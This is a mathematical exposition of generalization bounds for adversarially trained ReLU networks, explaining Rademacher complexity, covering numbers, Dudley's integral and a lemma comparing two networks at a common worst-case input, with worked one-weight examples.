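# Covering-number bounds on the adversarial loss of deep ReLU networks

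## What is the adversarial loss class, and why does its size matter?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the learner searches for the most damaging alteration of each training input and fits the network to the altered inputs. This works far better on the training data than on new data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that under attack classified about 96% of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Later training methods narrowed the gap to roughly 80% on training data and 60% on test data, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity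 of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

Learning theory offers upper bounds on such gaps. A typical bound applies to every network in some class at once. It limits how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data, and this limit shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the richness of the class. For networks under attack, the relevant class consists of worst-case losses, and covering numbers are one way to measure its richness.

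### Networks, attacks and losses

A ReLU network with $l$ layers computes

$$f(x)=W_l\,\rho\big(W_{l-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x)\cdots)\big),$$

where the input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, the $W_j$ are matrices of weights, and $\rho(t)=\max\{t,0\}$ acts on each coordinate separately. A network with one hidden layer has $l=2$. The width $h$ is the largest dimension of any layer, counting the input.

The theory requires each weight matrix to have Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most $M_j$. This also bounds the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector's Euclidean length, because the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Since $\rho$ never moves two numbers further apart, the network's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs) is at most $M_1M_2\cdots M_l$. This product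 appears in nearly every bound on the subject.

The training sample $S$ consists of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$, independent draws from an unknown distribution, with $\|x_i\|_2\le B$. In the binary case the label is $+1$ or $-1$, the network outputs one number, and its sign is the prediction. The loss is $\ell(f(x),y)=\phi(yf(x))$ for some Lipschitz function $\phi$ that never increases and takes values in $[0,C]$, so a confident correct answer costs little. (With $K$ classes the network outputs $K$ scores, and a margin loss takes over the role of $\phi$.)

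The attacker may replace $x$ by any point of the perturbation set

$$U(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ greatly affects how far the input can move. For $p=\infty$, every coordinate may change by $\varepsilon$, so the altered input can be at Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from the original. On CIFAR-10, where $d=3072$, the common setting $\varepsilon=8/255$ allows a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, or roughly 55 times $\varepsilon$.

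The adversarial loss is the largest loss the attacker can cause:

$$\tilde\ell_f(x,y)=\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

For a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the adversarial loss has a closed form. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) shows that the worst alteration lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, so the adversarial loss is $\phi(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_q)$. Networks in general have no such formula. Even with one hidden layer, the attacker must maximise a non-concave function, and merely checking whether a given model is robust at a given input is NP-hard.

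The adversarial loss class $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ is the set of functions $(x,y)\mapsto\tilde\ell_f(x,y)$, one for each network $f$ that satisfies the norm bounds. The robust generalization gap is $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$, where $\tilde R(f)$ is the expected adversarial loss on new data and $\tilde R_n(f)$ is the average adversarial loss over the training sample.

### From the gap to the class

If we fix a network before drawing the sample, the average of its $n$ independent bounded losses lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its expectation. But training uses the sample to select the network, and a sufficiently flexible class will contain networks that do well on those $n$ examples by luck. The standard remedy is to bound the largest gap between average and expected loss over the whole class, which covers whichever network training returns.

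Rademacher complexity measures how much room a class has for luck. Toss a fair coin for each example to get signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$, then look for the function in the class whose values line up best with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

A class with a single function has complexity zero, since its correlation with random signs averages to zero. At the other extreme, a class that can produce every pattern of values in $[0,C]$ on the sample has complexity $C/2$. The complexity of $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

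Yin and colleagues obtained the bound on which everything else rests. In the form that Xiao and colleagues give it, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

(The 2018 version has an additional factor $C$ in front of the complexity. The two agree when losses lie between 0 and 1.)

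The standard proof applies because the adversarial loss is a bounded function of an example. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* show where the constants come from. The 2 comes from symmetrization, which compares the sample with an imaginary second sample and swaps examples between the two by coin toss. The 3 comes from using McDiarmid's inequality twice. This inequality limits how far a quantity strays from its mean when no single example affects it much. The first use controls the largest gap, and the second replaces the complexity averaged over all samples with the complexity on the sample at hand. The second use counts twice because the complexity is multiplied by 2 in the bound.

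The last term is small in practice, about 0.022 for 50,000 examples, losses in $[0,1]$ and $\delta=0.01$. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the complexity term. If the complexity of $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ reaches $C/2$, the bound on the gap is at least $C$, which holds even without the theorem.

Bounding the generalization gap by the Rademacher complexity loses little for the class as a whole. Yin and colleagues point to a converse result that the largest gap over a class is also at least of the order of its Rademacher complexity. The bound can be very loose for a single trained network, because training need not return the member of the class with the largest gap.

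In the binary case, $\phi$ never increases, so the largest loss occurs where $yf(x')$ is smallest, and $\tilde\ell_f(x,y)=\phi(\min_{x'\in U(x)}yf(x'))$. Talagrand's contraction lemma then removes $\phi$ but not the minimum, bounding the complexity of the adversarial loss class by the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$ times the complexity of the functions $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'\in U(x)}yf(x')$.

### Measuring a class by covering it

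The class $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ is infinite, but many of its members are nearly the same on the sample. To make "nearly" precise, measure the size of a function by its root mean square on the sample,

$$\|h\|_S=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i,y_i)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

and the distance between two functions by the size of their difference. A $\zeta$-cover of a class is a set of functions such that every member of the class lies within distance $\zeta$ of one of them. The covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\zeta)$ is the smallest number of functions that will do. It grows as the resolution $\zeta$ becomes finer, and it grows quickly with dimension. Rebeschini, in *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, gives the basic estimate: covering a ball of radius $r$ in $k$ dimensions takes at least $(r/\zeta)^k$ points and at most $(3r/\zeta)^k$, for $\zeta\le r$.

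Covers help because finite classes are easy. Massart's lemma states that if a class has $N$ functions, each of size at most $c$, then

$$\mathfrak R_S\le c\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{n}}.$$

The proof starts with a single function $h$, whose correlation $Z_h=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_ih(x_i,y_i)$ has mean zero and satisfies $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z_h}\le e^{\lambda^2c^2/2n}$ for every $\lambda>0$. The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the $N$ exponentials, so taking logarithms gives $\mathbb E\max_hZ_h\le\frac{\log N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda c^2}{2n}$. The best choice of $\lambda$ makes the two terms equal and yields the lemma. Because the bound depends on $N$ only through $\log N$, a class can have exponentially many functions and still have small complexity, which is why covering numbers as large as $(3r/\zeta)^k$ are tolerable.

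For an infinite class whose members have size at most $c$, pick a $\zeta$-cover from within it and replace each function by its nearest neighbour in the cover. The replacement changes the correlation with the signs by at most $\zeta$, and Massart's lemma handles the cover:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le\zeta+c\sqrt{\frac{2\log\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\zeta)}{n}}.$$

This bound is weak because it uses only one resolution. A fine cover contains many functions, and the lemma counts each of them at the full size $c$, even though neighbouring functions hardly differ.

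Dudley's integral avoids the overcharge by using all resolutions together. Kakade, in *Dudley’s Theorem and Packing Numbers*, proves it by a technique called chaining. Take covers at resolutions $c$, $c/2$, $c/4$ and so on, the coarsest consisting of the zero function alone. Any $h$ can then be reached from zero by a chain of steps, each going from its neighbour in one cover to its neighbour in the next finer one, plus a small remainder. By the triangle inequality, the step that arrives at resolution $\zeta_j=c/2^j$ has length at most $\zeta_j+\zeta_{j-1}=3\zeta_j$. With $N_j$ functions in the $j$-th cover, there are at most $N_jN_{j-1}\le N_j^2$ different steps of this kind. Massart's lemma therefore charges $6\zeta_j\sqrt{\log N_j/n}$ for them. Summing over $j$ and comparing the sum with an integral gives

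$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le\inf_{0\le\alpha\le c/2}\Big\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{c/2}\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\zeta)}\,d\zeta\Big\}.$$

The fine covers contain many functions, but these now enter the bound only through short steps. In Kakade's example, the covering number is at most $(1/\zeta)^k$, similar to that of a grid over $k$ weights. Using a single resolution gives a bound of order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$, and the integral reduces it to order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

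### A class with one weight

The smallest useful example, which Xiao and colleagues also work through, is the class of functions $x\mapsto wx$ with a single weight $|w|\le M$ and inputs $|x|\le B$, and with no attacker yet. Two members differ by

$$|w_1x-w_2x|=|w_1-w_2|\,|x|\le|w_1-w_2|\,B,$$

so they lie within $\zeta$ of each other whenever their weights lie within $\zeta/B$. It is enough to cover the interval $[-M,M]$ by pieces of length $2\zeta/B$ and keep the midpoint of each. The interval has length $2M$, so the covering number is at most $MB/\zeta$, rounded up to a whole number. With $M=2$, $B=3$ and $\zeta=0.5$, twelve functions stand in for the whole class.

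Functions in this class have size at most $MB$. A cover at the single resolution $\zeta=MB/\sqrt n$ has about $\sqrt n$ members and bounds the complexity by roughly $MB(1+\sqrt{\log n})/\sqrt n$. Dudley's integral, with $\alpha=0$ and the rounding included, gives a bound of just under $8MB/\sqrt n$, with no logarithmic factor.

Both figures can be checked against a direct bound, because linear classes need no covering. A bound in *Machine Learning Theory*, the lecture notes of Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), specialises here to $\frac Mn\sqrt{\sum_ix_i^2}$, which is at most $MB/\sqrt n$. The integral therefore gives the right dependence on $M$, $B$ and $n$, but its constant is about eight times too large. Although chaining improves the rate, this constant makes the integral bound numerically worse than the cruder single-resolution bound for any realistic sample. At $n=10{,}000$ the single-resolution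 bound is about $4MB/\sqrt n$, and the integral bound becomes the smaller of the two only beyond $10^{20}$ examples.

The calculation depends on evaluating both functions at the same $x$. Under attack, $w_1$ and $w_2$ can have different worst-case inputs, so the first line of the argument no longer applies. The closed form avoids this problem when there is one weight, but a deep network has no closed form. Much of the early work on networks dealt with this by changing the loss.

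### Direct bounds and surrogate bounds

A direct bound controls the complexity of the adversarial loss class itself, with the maximum over $U(x)$ left in place. A surrogate bound first replaces the adversarial loss with a more tractable function and then controls that function's complexity. Awasthi and colleagues introduced this distinction to set their result for one hidden layer apart from earlier ones. A direct bound has the expected adversarial loss on the left of the inequality and its training average on the right, so subtracting that average from both sides bounds the robust generalization gap.

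Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, replaced the network $f$ with a tree transform $Tf$. An input to $f$ influences the output along many paths, each running through one unit per layer, and an attacker must choose a single perturbation for all of them. $Tf$ allows a different worst-case perturbation on every path. This freedom can only raise the loss, so the loss of $Tf$ is an upper bound on the adversarial loss of $f$. The complexity of the transformed class is moderate, of the same order as bounds for ordinary training. However, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* that the distance between $Tf$ and $f$ grows exponentially with depth.

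Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The relaxation replaces the attacker's non-concave problem with one that is solvable in polynomial time, maximising a linear function over a convex set of matrices. This too gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

To see what such an upper bound can deliver, write $\hat R(f)$ and $\hat R_n(f)$ for the expected and average surrogate loss, and $\Delta$ for the complexity and confidence terms together. The surrogate theorem gives

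$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+\Delta.$$

This is a valid guarantee on the adversarial loss for new data. Subtract the adversarial training loss, though, and the gap is only known to satisfy

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le\big[\hat R_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\big]+\Delta.$$

The bracketed term is the surrogate's slack on the training data, and it need not shrink with more data. Suppose a network has adversarial training loss 0.02 and surrogate training loss 0.60, with $\Delta=0.05$. The theorem then guarantees an adversarial loss of at most 0.65 on new data. This allows a gap of 0.63 between the adversarial losses on new and training data, however small the complexity of the surrogate class.

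Fixing the attack fails for a different reason. Gao and Wang's *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (2021) bounds the loss under the fast gradient sign method, which moves each input coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. For networks with low-rank weight matrices, the bound does not grow with depth. But the method produces only one point of $U(x)$, where the loss may be smaller than the adversarial loss, so an upper bound on the loss at that point for new data does not bound the adversarial loss. Mustafa and colleagues object that a real attacker can use another method. The proof also requires the gradient of the loss to stay above a fixed threshold everywhere, and Xiao and colleagues note that the bound goes to infinity as that threshold goes to zero.

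Surrogates that bound the adversarial loss from above have a practical advantage: a computer can evaluate the right-hand side of the resulting bound, so they can certify a particular trained network. The right-hand side of a direct bound contains the true adversarial training loss, which for a large network people can usually only estimate from below by running a strong attack. A tight surrogate may well be the better tool for certification. But the fall from 96% to 47% is a difference between two adversarial accuracies, and explaining it has to start from a bound on that difference.

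## How can two networks be compared when each has its own worst-case inputs?

The class with one weight was easy to cover because both functions received the same $x$. Proofs for deep networks without an attacker peel layers off or cover them one at a time, and they also rely on the training inputs staying fixed at every step. An attacker changes those inputs differently for each network.

### Peeling off the last layer

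Write the network as $f(x)=W_l\,\rho(W_{l-1}v(x))$, where $v(x)$ is the vector that arrives at layer $l-1$ (for $l=2$ it is $x$ itself). Let $\mathcal F_l$ be the class of $l$-layer networks with a single output that satisfy the norm bounds. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, describe the usual way of reducing the complexity of $\mathcal F_l$ to that of $\mathcal F_{l-1}$:

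$$\begin{aligned}
\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_l)&=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,W_l\,\rho(W_{l-1}v(x_i))\\
&\le M_l\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,\rho(W_{l-1}v(x_i))\Big\|_2\\
&\le 2M_lM_{l-1}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,v(x_i)\Big\|_2=2M_l\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_{l-1}).
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second uses the contraction lemma to remove $\rho$. The lemma applies because, among all matrices $W_{l-1}$ with a given Frobenius norm, the vector is longest when only one row is nonzero, which reduces the vector to one number. The factor 2 comes from handling an absolute value. The final equality holds because a last layer of norm $M_{l-1}$ can always point along the vector $\sum_i\sigma_iv(x_i)$.

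After $l-1$ rounds, only the inputs are left. Their random signs make the cross terms cancel in expectation, so $\mathbb E\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|_2^2=\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2\le nB^2$. This gives the bound $2^{l-1}M_1\cdots M_l\,B/\sqrt n$. Golowich and colleagues peel inside a logarithm, which reduces the exponential factor $2^{l-1}$ to $\sqrt{2l\log2}+1$. For ten layers, the factor falls from 512 to about 4.7.

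Now let the attacker in. For a network $f$, let $x_i^*(f)$ be the point of $U(x_i)$ where $y_if$ is smallest. The contraction lemma has already disposed of $\phi$, and the labels disappear into the random signs, so the quantity to bound is $\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i^*(f))$. The same chain becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,f(x_i^*(f))
&\le 2M_lM_{l-1}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,v(x_i^*(f))\Big\|_2\\
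&\overset{?}{\le}\;2M_l\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{g\in\mathcal F_{l-1}}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,g(x_i^*(g)).
\end{aligned}$$

Xiao and colleagues point out that the recursion fails at the step marked with a question mark. The last line is the adversarial complexity of networks with $l-1$ layers, so it uses the worst-case inputs for the shorter network $g$. The line above it uses the worst-case inputs for the full network $f$, and no argument allows us to replace one set of inputs with the other.

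Two networks can have different worst-case inputs even if they share the same first layer and have only one weight per layer. For example, with $x=1$, label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst input for the one-layer network $g(x)=x$ is 0.9. Adding a second layer with weight $-1$ gives $f(x)=-\rho(x)$, whose worst input is 1.1.

We could decline to make the swap and carry $x_i^*(f)$ down through all the layers. Each peeling step would remain valid, since contraction works for any set of output values, wherever the inputs came from. The trouble then appears at the bottom, where the remaining factor is

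$$\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_f\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,x_i^*(f)\Big\|_2.$$

The original inputs cancel as before and contribute $B/\sqrt n$. The perturbations may not cancel, because the supremum is taken after the random signs $\sigma_i$ are drawn. If for some $f$ the attacker pushes the inputs with $\sigma_i=+1$ in one direction and those with $\sigma_i=-1$ in the opposite direction, the perturbations add up. We cannot exclude this without a formula for the attack, so for a Euclidean attack the best general bound on the factor is $B/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$, in which the $\varepsilon$ term does not shrink as $n$ grows.

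The tree transform of Khim and Loh avoids the problem but changes the loss. It perturbs each path separately, and each perturbation has a closed form. It shifts the input of a first-layer unit with weights $w$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, up or down depending on the signs of the weights along the path. The training inputs stay fixed, so peeling works, and the attack contributes a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

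### Covering one layer at a time

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a covering bound for ordinary networks one layer at a time, starting from the input. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the training inputs. We choose a finite set of matrices such that every allowed $W_1$ has a stand-in $\hat W_1$ in the set with $\|W_1X-\hat W_1X\|_F\le\delta_1$. Once we pick a stand-in, the second layer's input is fixed at $\hat X_1=\rho(\hat W_1X)$. We can then choose a finite set for the second layer that is accurate on $\hat X_1$, and so on up to layer $l$.

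Write $X_j$ for the true output of layer $j$ and $\hat X_j$ for its stand-in. The errors build up according to

$$\|X_j-\hat X_j\|_F\le M_j\,\|X_{j-1}-\hat X_{j-1}\|_F+\delta_j,$$

because layer $j$ stretches the error it inherits by at most $M_j$ and adds $\delta_j$ of its own. The number of networks in the final cover is the product of the numbers of choices at each layer, so the logarithms add.

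This is worthwhile because each stand-in has to agree with the true matrix only on a known list of inputs, and two matrices with quite different entries may give nearly the same products $W_jX_{j-1}$. Bartlett and colleagues show that the logarithm of the number of stand-ins for one layer is at most about $(ab/\delta)^2\log(2h^2)$, where $a$ bounds the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the matrix's rows and $b$ is the Frobenius norm of the data entering the layer. The width $h$ appears explicitly only in the factor $\log(2h^2)$, which is about 14.5 at $h=1000$. A grid over the matrix entries would have to cover a million of them at that width.

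Under attack the first step already fails, because $X$ is replaced by a matrix whose columns $x_i^*(f)$ depend on all of $W_1,\dots,W_l$. We need the inputs to choose stand-ins for the first layer, but we can't determine the inputs without the last layer. Xiao and colleagues describe the same circularity at every later stage, since the data entering layer $j$ depend on the layers after it as well as the layers before it.

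There is also the more basic difficulty already met with one weight: the adversarial losses of $f$ and $g$ come from different inputs. The obvious remedy is the triangle inequality. For functions $x\mapsto wx$ with $|w|\le M$, write $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ for the worst inputs of $w_1$ and $w_2$. Then

$$|w_1x_1^*-w_2x_2^*|\le|w_1-w_2|\,|x_1^*|+|w_2|\,|x_1^*-x_2^*|\le|w_1-w_2|(B+\varepsilon)+2M\varepsilon.$$

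A finer grid of weights shrinks only the first term. In an earlier draft of their paper, Xiao and colleagues use this calculation to explain why the naive approach fails. The cover cannot reach resolutions below $2M\varepsilon$, so the resulting complexity bound does not tend to zero as $n$ grows. Peeling left much the same remainder.

But $2M\varepsilon$ is far too pessimistic. Take $x=1$, label $+1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the weights $0.01$ and $-0.01$. The worst inputs are at opposite ends of the interval, 0.9 and 1.1, yet the worst-case values, $0.009$ and $-0.011$, differ by only 0.02. The adversarial loss depends only on the worst-case value, so we can hope to compare the losses of two networks without tracking their worst inputs.

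### One input for both networks

Xiao and colleagues do this with a short lemma. Take any two networks $f$ and $g$ and any example $(x,y)$. Then some point $\bar x$ in $U(x)$ satisfies

$$|\tilde\ell_f(x,y)-\tilde\ell_g(x,y)|\le|\ell(f(\bar x),y)-\ell(g(\bar x),y)|.$$

The left side compares two maxima, found at two different inputs, while the right side compares the two networks at a single input $\bar x$, as in the theory without an attacker. This input is called an intermediate adversarial example.

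For the proof, let $x_f$ be an input in $U(x)$ where $f$ suffers its largest loss, and $x_g$ one where $g$ does.

Suppose that $\tilde\ell_f(x,y)\ge\tilde\ell_g(x,y)$. Choose $\bar x=x_f$. The loss of $g$ at $x_f$ cannot exceed its largest loss, so $\tilde\ell_g(x,y)\ge\ell(g(x_f),y)$, and therefore

$$0\le\tilde\ell_f(x,y)-\tilde\ell_g(x,y)\le\ell(f(x_f),y)-\ell(g(x_f),y).$$

Suppose instead that $\tilde\ell_f(x,y)<\tilde\ell_g(x,y)$. Choose $\bar x=x_g$ and exchange the roles of $f$ and $g$:

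$$0<\tilde\ell_g(x,y)-\tilde\ell_f(x,y)\le\ell(g(x_g),y)-\ell(f(x_g),y).$$

Taking absolute values finishes both cases. The common point is always the worst input of whichever network has the larger adversarial loss.

The proof uses the elementary fact that the difference between two functions' maxima is at most the largest difference between the functions at a single point. It doesn't use a formula for the optimal attack, and $f$ need not be linear, shallow or even a neural network. The maxima only have to exist, which they do whenever the loss is continuous in the input and $U(x)$ is closed and bounded, as every $\ell_p$ ball is. If the maxima did not exist, the inequality would still hold for the suprema up to an arbitrarily small error.

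The lemma requires $x_f$ and $x_g$ to be true maximizers of their respective networks' losses. If $x_g$ were merely the point that some attack algorithm returned, $g$ might have a larger loss at $x_f$ than at $x_g$, and the middle step of the first case would fail. The lemma therefore applies to the adversarial loss itself but not, in general, to the loss under a particular attack method.

The lemma also resolves a doubt that Xiao and colleagues raise in the earlier draft, that the adversarial function might not be Lipschitz in the weight even when the original function is. If changing the weight by $t$ changes the output by at most $Lt$ at every point of $U(x)$, then the worst-case output also changes by at most $Lt$, even though the worst-case input can change abruptly.

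To use the lemma on a whole sample, apply it to each example separately. This gives one common point $\bar x_i$ per example. If $L_\phi$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$, then

$$\|\tilde\ell_f-\tilde\ell_g\|_S\le L_\phi\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|f(\bar x_i)-g(\bar x_i)|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The maximum over $U(x_i)$ has disappeared from the calculation, although its influence survives in the position of $\bar x_i$.

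### The one-weight class under attack

The class with a single weight shows how this helps. Let $M=2$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and suppose we want a cover at resolution $\zeta=0.1$. As with the networks above, we omit $\phi$ and cover the functions $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'\in U(x)}y\,wx'$.

The earlier bound $MB/\zeta$ gives 20 functions when there is no attacker. With an attacker, the lemma gives a common input $\bar x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so $|\bar x|\le B+\varepsilon=1.1$, and two members of the class differ by at most $1.1\,|w_1-w_2|$. Each weight must now lie within $0.1/1.1\approx0.091$ of a chosen one, instead of within 0.1, so the cover needs 22 functions. The general bound becomes $M(B+\varepsilon)/\zeta$. The triangle inequality could not have produced a cover at this resolution, because $2M\varepsilon=0.4$ is already larger than $\zeta=0.1$.

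Here the worst-case value is exactly $y\,wx-\varepsilon|w|$, so we can check the lemma against it. For $x=1$, label $-1$ and weights 1.5 and 1.4, the worst-case values are $-1.65$ and $-1.54$, which differ by 0.11. The first is lower, so $\bar x=1.1$ and the lemma's bound is $0.1\times1.1=0.11$, which equals the true difference. For the weights $\pm0.01$ in the earlier example, the lemma gives 0.022, slightly more than the true difference of 0.02.

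Two extra functions make little difference to the bound because it depends on the logarithm of the number of functions, and that logarithm rises only from 3.00 to 3.09. The larger effect is that the functions can now reach 2.2 instead of 2. In Dudley's integral, the two effects together replace $B$ by $B+\varepsilon$ everywhere, so the bound rises from just under $8MB/\sqrt n$ to just under $8M(B+\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$. At $n=10{,}000$ that is 0.176, compared with 0.16 without the attacker. A cover built from the triangle inequality would leave the bound above 0.4 for every $n$.

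An attack term of order $M\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ is also tight up to a constant factor. Yin and colleagues used the closed form to study linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the vector of $d$ weights has Euclidean norm at most $M$. They proved that the attack adds at most $M\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ to the complexity, and that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant multiple of this amount. For $d=1$, the amount is $M\varepsilon/\sqrt n$.

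Xiao and colleagues remark that their method recovers the known bound for linear functions. This is true in one dimension, apart from the constant. With $d$ weights, the lemma still gives the correct distance, at most $\|w_1-w_2\|_2(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but the number of points in a grid over a $d$-dimensional ball of weights grows exponentially with $d$. Dudley's integral turns this growth into an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ that the direct calculation does not have. The loss from the grid will matter much more for networks.

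### The common point still moves

The lemma allows two networks to be compared at a single input $\bar x$, but $\bar x$ depends on both networks, so the sample is still not fixed. For example, with $x=1$, label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the network with weight 1.5 is compared at $\bar x=0.9$ with the network with weight 1.4, but at $\bar x=1.1$ with the network with weight $-0.5$.

This causes a problem when we build a cover. Given $f$, we want a member $g$ of the cover that is close to $f$ at the points $\bar x_i$, but we do not know those points until we have chosen $g$. The layer-by-layer construction of Bartlett and colleagues cannot handle this because it requires a list of inputs fixed in advance.

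The safe course is to demand accuracy at every input the attacker might use:

$$|f(x')-g(x')|\le\frac{\zeta}{L_\phi}\quad\text{for every }i\text{ and every }x'\in U(x_i).$$

The adversarial losses of $f$ and $g$ are then within $\zeta$ of each other on the sample, wherever the common points are. The condition is stronger than a cover of the adversarial loss class needs. It counts two networks as far apart if they disagree badly at inputs in $U(x_i)$ where both have small losses, even if their adversarial losses are identical. The proofs use the stronger condition because nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

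The condition involves infinitely many inputs, and there are two practical ways to meet it. A weight cover makes every matrix of $g$ close to the corresponding matrix of $f$, so the outputs are close at all inputs of bounded size, wherever $\bar x_i$ lies, but the cover has to account for every entry of every matrix. A perturbation cover places a finite grid on each $U(x_i)$ and adds the grid points to the sample. The list of inputs is then fixed again, though much longer, and the layer-by-layer construction can be applied to it, provided the networks do not change much between neighbouring grid points.

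## What does the argument give for networks with one hidden layer?

For networks with one hidden layer, a weight cover is simple enough to follow in full. Awasthi and colleagues used one to prove the first direct bound on the adversarial loss of a neural network. Their bound tends to zero as the sample grows, but it increases with the number of weights, and at realistic sample sizes it exceeds the largest value the network can output. They also began a second argument, specific to ReLU networks, that they hoped would remove the dependence on the number of weights.

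### The class and the bound

The network has $h_1$ hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{h_1}u_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x).$$

The vectors $w_j$ are the rows of $W_1$, and the numbers $u_j$ are the entries of $W_2$. The class requires $\|u\|_1\le\Lambda$ and $\|w_j\|_p\le W$ for every neuron $j$, instead of Frobenius bounds. Since $p$ now denotes the norm on the weights, we use $r$ for the attack norm, and the attacker may choose any $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon$. Let $B_r$ bound the $r$-norm of the training inputs, so $B_2$ is the earlier $B$.

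As before, $\phi$ comes out at the price of its Lipschitz constant. What remains is the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ of functions $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'\in U(x)}yf(x')$. With the logarithm that its proof yields, Theorem 7 of Awasthi and colleagues reads

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(h_1+1)\log(36n)}\Big),\qquad c=\Lambda W D\,(B_r+\varepsilon),$$

where $D=\max(1,d^{\,1-1/p-1/r})$ converts between the two norms. The theorem holds for any activation function that is Lipschitz and maps zero to zero, with its Lipschitz constant as an extra factor. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, but the sigmoid does not, because its value at zero is one half.

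The constant $c$ bounds $|f(x')|$ at every input the attacker can reach. Any class bounded by $c$ has complexity at most $c$, so the theorem improves on this bound only when the expression in large brackets is smaller than $\sqrt n$.

### Two covers and one finite class

The proof starts with two finite sets. The first covers the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\Lambda$ to within $\delta_1$ and contains an approximation $\bar u$ to the outer weights. The second covers the $\ell_p$ ball of radius $W$ to within $\delta_2$ and contains an approximation $\bar w_j$ to each hidden weight vector. Replacing the weights of any network $f$ in the class with these approximations gives a nearby network $g$.

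To bound the distance between their worst-case values, we compare them at a common input $\bar x$. Awasthi and colleagues choose it inside the proof, in the same way that Xiao and colleagues later isolated as the lemma on intermediate adversarial examples. At that input,

$$|f(\bar x)-g(\bar x)|\le\sum_j|u_j|\,|\rho(w_j\cdot\bar x)-\rho(\bar w_j\cdot\bar x)|+\sum_j|u_j-\bar u_j|\,|\rho(\bar w_j\cdot\bar x)|.$$

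The activation does not stretch distances, so we can drop $\rho$ from both sums. Hölder's inequality then gives $|(w_j-\bar w_j)\cdot\bar x|\le\delta_2\|\bar x\|_{p^*}$, where $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and likewise $|\bar w_j\cdot\bar x|\le W\|\bar x\|_{p^*}$. Because $\bar x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a training input, $\|\bar x\|_{p^*}\le D(B_r+\varepsilon)$. Altogether

$$|f(\bar x)-g(\bar x)|\le(\Lambda\delta_2+W\delta_1)\,D\,(B_r+\varepsilon).$$

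The resolutions $\delta_1=\Lambda/(2\sqrt n)$ and $\delta_2=W/(2\sqrt n)$ make this error exactly $c/\sqrt n$, which accounts for the 1 in the large brackets.

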